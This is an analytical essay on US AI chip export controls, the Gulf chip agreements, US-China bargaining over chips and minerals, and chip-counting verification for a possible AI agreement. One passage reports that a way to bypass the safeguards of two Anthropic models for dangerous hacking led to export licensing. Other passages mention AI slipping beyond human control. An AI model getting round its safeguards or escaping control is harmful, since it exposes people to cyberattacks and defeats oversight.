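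Biden's officials answered that China had hardly any chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were smuggling and stockpiling Western ones. Because the rule never took effect, nobody can measure how many buyers it would have driven away. Later events suggest the officials were right, at least for the first years. Chinese companies would be unlikely to have ordered so many H200s for 2026 if Huawei could both meet their needs and export.

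That answer depends on China's chip shortage lasting. Beijing could also decide to export some chips for political reasons even while its own companies lack them. A government that learns that the United States will cap its chip imports has reason to support another supplier long before that supplier is ready.

### Repeal and a second attempt

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement "in the future". Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies at the time. The same day, the bureau warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative to American chips, could violate US export controls.

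No replacement appeared for the rest of the year. In March 2026, the press learned that Commerce Department officials had drafted a worldwide licensing scheme. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), it would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The draft based its conditions on the size of the purchase and had no fixed groups of countries. Freifeld reported for Reuters that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances. For 200,000 or more, officials considered asking the buyer's country for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

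The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, a week after the first reports (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). A former official quoted by Republic World (2026) thought the administration was probably divided over how to reconcile AI supremacy with national security. Two administrations with very different views both drafted a worldwide scheme, which suggests the problem is real. But the second would have used licences partly to attract investment, which does nothing to keep chips from China.

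The bureau's formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several of the exceptions. It kept an exception for companies that make or store chips on their way to customers outside the embargoed countries. Polish and Indian companies again need no licence to buy AI chips for their own use at home.

The same regulation has controls on rented computing power and on five countries with a risk of diversion. These address the leak to China without capping every country, which considerably weakens the case for worldwide licensing. If the bureau can enforce these controls, only the argument about location still supports a limit on Poland. If it can't, a cap would at least limit how many chips could leak through any one country.

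### Exporting American AI as a package

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was based on a fear Nvidia and Oracle had expressed, that countries unable to get American AI would turn to China. It called for exporting American chips, models, software and standards together to allies and partners, and for stricter enforcement against diversion, including ways to check where exported chips are. The same day, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme (Executive Order 14320).

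The department launched the programme on 16 March 2026, three days after it withdrew its draft on worldwide licences. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai caution against treating the programme as the draft's successor, because a different agency runs it and the two had developed side by side.

In November the department chose the first 33 consortia, each of which had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026)). According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu. Chosen packages get faster export reviews, diplomatic support and priority referrals for federal financing.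 Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the whole package.

The Diffusion Rule offered buyers more chips in return for better security, while the export programme offers sellers help in finding customers. Its first list was a selection of vendors, so it doesn't show how much anyone has bought. In June, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. That warning seems justified in the case of Salesforce, a software company that joined the November list while telling the public that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Public support is easier to justify where a customer would otherwise choose a Chinese supplier, or where the seller needs financing that banks won't provide.

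### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration went back to negotiating with the largest foreign customers for US chips one country at a time. The president was in Saudi Arabia when his officials announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, and on the same trip he agreed on AI projects with the UAE. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That month Microsoft said it had already assembled the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft's two amounts total about 410 million TPP, roughly half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed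 all ordinary buyers in the UAE.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, the group of closer partners. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's role as a defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The move alone would have exempted the UAE from the usual licence requirement for AI chips, but the bureau kept the requirement and made exceptions to it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Certain parties named in the regulation may now receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Some news reports said that such exports had become licence-free in general, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment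 to the UAE* corrects.

Qatar followed on 23 November, when the US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for the national AI company QAI and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports at tens of billions of dollars and mentions rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks. The 300,000 figure is a ceiling on future licences and does not show how many chips Qatar has received.

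The announcement doesn't say which chips Qatar will get. If they are all B200s, they total 10.8 billion TPP, almost 14 times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a country. But QAI's share would be 3.6 billion, less than the roughly 5.1 billion the rule would have allowed a validated national operator by 2027. Large American cloud companies could probably have placed the other 200,000 chips under their own limits. So the amounts are not obviously larger than those the Biden administration was prepared to accept in a country with trusted operators. The main change is that each Gulf government negotiates its own terms, whereas any operator could read the conditions for validation in the published rule. Negotiated terms can be stricter, but a buyer can't predict them, and a president can combine them with investment or military support.

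### Restrictions on the models themselves

In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two finished models for much of the world's population, without announcing a policy. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the following account.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. The department reportedly acted because there was a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use them for dangerous hacking, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

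A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Otherwise, only approved American institutions could use it. On 1 July, after a 19-day interruption, Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

The government relied on its general powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the export regulations rather than on the control on weights, which it had never enforced and repealed five months later. The June letter went further than the Diffusion Rule because it covered use as well as possession and at first made no exception for allies. Under the rule, people in most countries could have kept using an American model over the internet, and companies from the eighteen partners could have held the weights. Legal commentators cited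 by Woodward and Rogoyski called the letter the first time Washington had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Until then, Washington had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

The letter affects how other governments judge offers of American AI, though it was not aimed at China in particular. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with Washington for decades.

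A government can protect itself from such a letter by buying chips for a data centre at home and running open-weight models on them. The chips may well be American, because China has few to export, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Opponents of the Diffusion Rule feared that American restrictions would drive foreign buyers to Huawei's hardware, but restrictions on American models could send them to Chinese models much sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing could stop its developers from publishing future models, which would limit this protection.

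## The case for bargaining: chips as a concession in trade talks

Some officials treat access to computing power as one of several assets the United States can trade for minerals, export orders or calmer relations with China. This view is less developed than the arguments for denying or selling chips, so the best guide to it is what American negotiators have done.

President Trump has treated export restrictions as a possible concession in trade talks since his first term. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, from buying American parts for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop most of its business. Trump, who was negotiating with China over tariffs at the time, announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get the company "back into business, fast". The department then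 replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine and a change of management.

His officials have described AI chips in the same way. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", the sites of that year's first trade talks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to magnets made from Chinese rare earths. That summer, after China agreed to speed up export licences for magnets, the administration also lifted a restriction on chip-design software that it had imposed weeks earlier.

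The opposing principle is that security controls should not be traded for money or concessions. In Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, to relax the chip rules. She refused and said "we don't negotiate on matters of national security". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made a similar argument in 2025 against letting the government profit from licences. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, applied the principle to Taiwan before the September summit. It wanted decisions on arms sales to be based on Taiwan's needs and American law, and "not used as bargaining leverage in any negotiation with Beijing".

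Opponents of bargaining over chip controls argue that if a chip is dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military, it remains dangerous even if China places a large order for soybeans. They also worry that allies will be less willing to cooperate. Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines for common security, and both have less reason to agree if an American president might later trade away the same restrictions.

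The best argument for trading chip controls for minerals is that minerals are a security matter too. American missiles, aircraft and radars need Chinese materials, so a president who eases a chip control to keep them coming is exchanging one military risk for another. It is harder to judge whether he gets enough in return.

### Two chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that global networks of finance, data and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new participant gains most by joining where the others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has domestic institutions able to do this, such as an agency that licenses exports.

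The United States has a strong position in AI chips and, with its allies, in the machines that make them, while China has one in minerals. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and hard drives. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China also accounts for 99% of primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of natural graphite. Gallium is used in radar chips and power electronics. China is also the leading refiner of germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and of antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants.

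China's position depends more on its refining capacity than on its mineral deposits. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of making aluminium, and other countries could extract it if they were willing to build the plants and pay more than the Chinese price. Building those plants takes years, as does building a chip industry.

In a short confrontation, China's controls on rare earths take effect sooner than American controls on chips, even if the American controls do more damage over a decade. A Chinese company that can't buy new AI chips keeps using the ones it has and falls behind gradually, but a factory that needs rare-earth magnets stops when its stock runs out. Ford closed an assembly plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, less than two months after China began requiring licences for some rare earths.

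Beijing had already answered chip controls with mineral controls. In December 2024, one day after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, China issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2026), the second clause in principle ended exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on buyers of graphite.

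### From the affiliates rule to the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Under this "affiliates rule", which the law firm Wiley explains in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a company faces the same restrictions as its owners if one or more listed parties hold at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. For instance, if Huawei owned 30% of a supplier and SMIC owned 25%, the rule would cover the supplier because their combined stake would be 55%.

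The rule changed little for AI chips, because every buyer in China already needed a licence for them. It mattered more for less advanced chips, factory equipment and parts, which an unlisted subsidiary could otherwise often buy without a licence.

China responded on 9 October by extending the licence requirements it had placed on certain rare earths in April to more rare earths, related technology, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. From December, a foreign manufacturer would have needed Beijing's permission to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China would have judged applications case by case if the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The rules might have let Chinese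 officials interfere with the supply of chips to American AI developers.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on "any and all critical software". Three weeks later, on 30 October, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and both governments backed off. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms:

- China suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It also dropped its investigations of American chip companies and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028.
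- The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025 and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. It also kept higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026.

The fact sheet doesn't mention access to AI chips. On his way to the meeting, President Trump said he would discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, but afterwards he said he had not. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had urged him not to offer them. Busan is the clearest case of the United States trading an export control, but the control it traded was a rule about subsidiaries.

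Two of the main Chinese concessions, on rare earths and on the investigations, reversed steps Beijing had taken during the trade war. The soybean target is also slightly below the roughly 27 million tonnes China bought in 2024. The United States, likewise, suspended a rule that was only six weeks old. Both sides mostly returned to where they had been. That is worth something if the alternative was a halt in trade, but China had shown that it could get an American export control suspended.

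### Beijing, May 2026

The Heritage Foundation expected China to use the May summit to seek easier export controls. China's Commerce Ministry spent the preceding days attacking the MATCH Act, the American bill on allied sales of chipmaking machines, as The Next Web reported in *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. Just before the leaders met, Washington made its own offer by clearing about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 at most.

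Accounts of the meeting differ. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Bloomberg TV that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (Hunnicutt 2026, for Reuters). President Trump told journalists on his plane that he and Xi had discussed both the H200 and "guardrails" for AI, according to The Next Web. Both could be right if the leaders discussed H200 sales but not the export controls themselves. None of the cleared companies had yet received an H200.

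The written results concerned goods other than chips. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy $17 billion worth of farm products other than soybeans each year. It also promised to address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The two governments set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", which by definition excludes advanced chips.

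CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the summit's discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing chip controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing, since they push Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. This fits China's treatment of the H200, but the attack on the MATCH Act suggests that Beijing still cares a good deal about chipmaking machines, because a ban on those limits what Chinese chipmakers can produce.

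In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, University of Memphis sociologist Junmin Wang instead describes the H200 approvals and China's suspension of mineral controls as parts of a mutual de-escalation over six months. This fairly describes the mood, though neither fact sheet ties the sale of AI chips to the supply of minerals.

### Washington, September 2026

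By September the two sides needed to extend the Busan truce, which was due to end in November. The United States wanted more rare earths and the farm purchases that China had promised. Bessent said China was on course with soybeans but behind on the other $17 billion of purchases, and American officials said rare-earth deliveries were also falling short. The leaders extended the truce by only two months, leaving tariffs, minerals and technology restrictions for later talks. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) is the source for this account.

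On AI, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). For example, if an AI system run by a company in one country attacked computers in the other, the company's government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The White House also said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

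The channel is the summits' most relevant result for anyone worried about AI accidents, and the United States announced no concession on chips to get it. That weakens the argument that Washington must offer computing power before Beijing will talk about safety. But the promise of a channel was easy to make, and neither side has yet had to keep it in a crisis.

A few days before the summit, Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The main obstacle to the American concession was therefore the Chinese government, which the concession was meant to please.

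### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 while it negotiated a broader trade deal (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). A week later, and days before President Trump was due in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, the United States announced new limits on rented computing power and on chips for countries where they might be diverted. American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

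The timing makes little sense as a bargaining tactic. A negotiator would normally threaten such a rule before the meeting and offer to withhold it in return for a concession. Instead, the rule took shape amid what *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (CBS News, 2026) called "internal divisions". The president wanted a deal, but the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang had strengthened others in Washington who wanted tighter controls.

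President Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November and announced no change on chips. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke of Iran, the trade balance and China's "insatiable appetite" for American farm goods. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought both sides preferred agriculture because it was easier to show results there.

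### Why China held its fire

China had more at stake in the new rule than in the H200 sales. According to Institute for Progress estimates cited by The Straits Times, Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures.

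Beijing also had an easy way to retaliate. The pause on the second clause of Announcement No. 46 was due to end on 27 November, and letting it lapse would have stopped exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States without any new order. On 24 November the ministry extended the pause instead. The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing aircraft.

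One reason for China to wait was that nobody yet knew how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while the US government decided what it wanted. If China had banned minerals and enforcement then turned out to be lax, China would have lost a truce over a rule that had little effect.

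Beijing also had reason to think it could do better by dealing directly with the president, who had lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang. Huang returned as chief executive before the end of the month. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that the president still believed in technology exports to China. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, because a party congress in 2027 will decide whether he gets a fourth term.

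Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and had not accepted the new curbs. He said Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. The short extensions fit this reading because they let China reconsider every couple of months.

The pauses end on different dates:

| Measure | Paused by | Pause ends |
|---|---|---|
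| Higher reciprocal tariffs on Chinese goods | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 under the Busan terms; January 2027 if it follows the rest of the truce |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths and related goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for American buyers | China | 27 January 2027 |
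| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | Not paused | In force |

The Chinese notice extends the pause in export controls on gallium until 17 days after the rest of the truce ends, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), although The Straits Times wrote that the November extension aligned the two dates. If talks fail on 10 January, China could therefore use the remaining days to press for a better offer before deciding on gallium. The ban on military users also continues, so the truce has done least for the buyers on whom the security case for bargaining depends.

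### What a traded control is still worth

For more than a year, bargaining has prevented a break in trade that could have closed factories in several countries. It has otherwise achieved little on minerals. In November 2025 the White House said that China's general licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. The following May the White House was asking about shortages again, and in September it was still hoping for shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

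Bargaining is difficult partly because the two countries are exchanging different kinds of goods. An AI chip delivered during a truce stays in a Chinese data centre for years, and a machine sold to a listed company's subsidiary stays in the subsidiary's factory. Gallium and magnets get used up, so China can resume its pressure soon after it stops deliveries. Trading chips for minerals therefore gives China a lasting benefit in return for supplies it can cut off. Stockpiling would reduce the imbalance. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so companies could store several years' supply during a truce if Chinese licences allowed it.

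Trading also affects deterrence, though not every control is meant to deter. A rule that simply keeps chips out of China works for as long as it is in force, whatever Beijing believes about it. A penalty such as the ZTE ban is different, because it is supposed to discourage the next company from breaking the law. Suppose a company would lose L from a ban, expects to get caught with probability p, and thinks the ban would survive the next round of trade talks with probability q. Its expected loss is then

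p × q × L

If companies come to believe that Beijing can get half of all bans like the one on ZTE lifted, the bans will deter them only as much as if the Bureau of Industry and Security caught half as many offenders. ZTE still had to pay a large fine under its settlement, but it survived because Washington lifted the ban at Beijing's request.

As Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat between governments also requires the other side to believe both that it will suffer if it acts and that it will be spared if it doesn't. A control can be negotiable and still meet this test if the United States ties it to a particular action and keeps its word. The affiliates rule came close for a while, because its suspension was matched to the suspension of China's October controls. The November rule undermined the assurance that China would be spared, because it imposed new restrictions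 within about a week after China renewed its side of the truce.

Congress may soon stop the president from offering Blackwell chips to China. The defence bill includes an 18-month ban on exporting them, and if it becomes law with that ban, China will gain nothing by pressing him for the chips. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argues that a negotiator can gain strength from having no power to concede. Even with the ban, though, the president could still suspend the affiliates rule or the limits on rented computing power if China let its mineral pauses expire in January.

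## The case for restraint: why some would not use computing power against China

Some critics think the United States should stop using access to computing power as a weapon. The Chinese government wants the controls lifted. Several scholars of law and international relations argue that an AI race with China would endanger both countries, whoever won. Some AI safety researchers think the scarcity of chips would be better used to police an agreement binding both sides, though not all of them want today's controls to end.

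### Beijing's objections

China's official objections change little from one American rule to the next. When Washington limited access to rented computing power in November 2026, the foreign ministry accused it of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) also quotes the ministry's charge of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law to other countries' dealings with one another. The commerce ministry complained of interference in trade between Chinese companies and those of third countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In July, the Chinese embassy in Washington had argued that supply chains reflect "the law of the market and the choices of businesses"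 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Beijing's most serious charge is that the United States wants to contain China. Xi Jinping said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials denied it. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said the following month that the restrictions were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. But in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security openly set out to impede an independent Chinese chip industry, so on chipmaking American documents support much of what Beijing says.

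The complaint about national security is weaker. In November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s. The university works on missiles and drones and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), the spokeswoman said she was not aware of the case and repeated China's objections. Several chips cannot train a large model, but American officials fear purchases like this when they say they cannot separate civilian buyers from military ones.

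Beijing also imposes the kind of trade restrictions it condemns. Its customs officers have held back H200s that Chinese businesses chose to buy, and its suspended rare-earth rules cover goods made abroad. This makes Beijing's appeal to free trade hard to accept as a principle, though it doesn't justify the American rules. China took its complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation should not review national security decisions.

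China presents itself as the more cooperative power. On 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the World AI Conference in July 2026 recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were hurting joint work on AI's risks. Xi's initiative calls for testing and risk assessment, but it doesn't offer foreigners a way to inspect Chinese data centres.

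### What a race does to safety rules

Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Critics of racing worry that such language encourages the belief that a country must give up safety oversight of AI to stay ahead of its rivals, which Abiri (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In May 2025, for example, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it.

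Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if it buys a lasting lead, if safety rules really slow developers down, and if the extra speed improves security. He rejects all three assumptions:

- On the lead, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- On speed, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
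- On security, he expects deregulation to help people who spread disinformation or make biological weapons, and eventually to put AI systems beyond human control.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The performance gap comes from a ranking in which people vote on chatbots' answers, so it is weak evidence of how models perform on the hardest tasks or how many users each country can serve. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and its findings may not apply well to AI.

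Abiri argues against deregulation, and a government could restrict chip exports while strictly regulating its own developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports both export controls and safety rules. The speed at which software spreads is even a reason to control chips, which nobody can copy. Abiri's argument bears on export policy mainly through politics, because officials who defend the controls as necessary to win a race will find it harder to ask American companies to slow down.

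A simple model shows how a lead and hostility pull against each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Caution costs speed, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The most caution the leader can afford is

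s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful than this, the rival would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

In the model, when the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. If export controls raised the lead to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. Supporters of denial are trying to increase the lead, while critics of racing fear an increase in enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model can't settle the dispute. It also leaves out competition among American companies.

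Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the race has properly begun. They see little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they count the H200 sales as evidence that Washington isn't racing consistently either. They fear that China will start racing if Americans keep insisting on a race. Public conduct is limited evidence, though, because a government could pursue superintelligence in secret. Alibaba's chief executive also named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025.

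### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and his co-authors argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might take risks it would otherwise refuse, and attacking or blockading Taiwan would interrupt the rival's supply of chips.

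The most direct evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They take turns spending resources, openly or secretly, on research, espionage, diplomacy or military force, and dice decide some outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

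In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese side seized TSMC's factories by military force. This set American companies back significantly, though disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI without stopping it. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to keep it from finishing. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait for safety reasons, although the organisers almost always offered that choice.

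Games like this can reveal a chain of decisions that planners have overlooked. They can also show that people who take AI risks seriously still cut corners under pressure. They can't show how likely an invasion is. The findings rest on the recollections of three organisers, who don't say how many games count as "most recent". Most players came from the United States and Europe, so the Chinese government in the game is largely a Western idea of it. The organisers built the game around a race. They later added a rule for computing power at a participant's request, which may have drawn players' attention to chip factories. They did not compare games with and without export controls.

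Seizing Taiwan would probably bring China few chips. TSMC's factories there need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines remotely. China's stronger motive would be to deny the chips to others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwan for its best chips. Export controls widen this difference by reducing what China would lose. The three recommend building chip factories outside Taiwan, which would reduce the danger without giving China more chips.

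*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the comfortable lead supporters of denial want is also what would most tempt China to use force. If China had no interest in superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race. If China is interested, it might refrain from attacking because it still hopes to win, but that would mean the race was dangerously close.

For this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to believe superintelligence was near and be willing to fight a nuclear power over it. Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt this, including that officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also far older than the AI industry, and the damage from a war would go well beyond chips. The controls may add to the danger, but the games don't justify treating the controls as its main cause.

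### Counting chips under an agreement

Some researchers hope that the United States and China will instead agree to limit dangerous AI development and check compliance by monitoring each other's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how this might work for a ban on training runs above a certain size.

1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are.
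2. Foreign inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
3. Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips do.
4. Inspectors test the record, for instance by repeating part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust.
5. They check whether the chip-hours they can't account for would be enough for a banned run.

New chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away, because signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres in that time. This check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

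Accounting for chip-hours gets harder as a country's computing power grows. Let C be the number of operations its declared chips could perform in a given period, and F the size of the smallest banned training run. Inspectors must account for at least this share of the total:

1 − F ÷ C

The table applies the formula to a ban on runs of 10^26 operations, over 90 days. It uses the H100's peak 16-bit speed, since inspectors can't assume a cheat will be inefficient.

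| Declared H100s | Possible operations in 90 days | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 35% |
| 200,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 93.5% |
| 1 million | 7.7 × 10^27 | 98.7% |

These shares are based on the assumption that chips in different data centres can work together on one model. Inspectors could make that harder by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Such groups could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips, so the permitted speed might have to keep falling.

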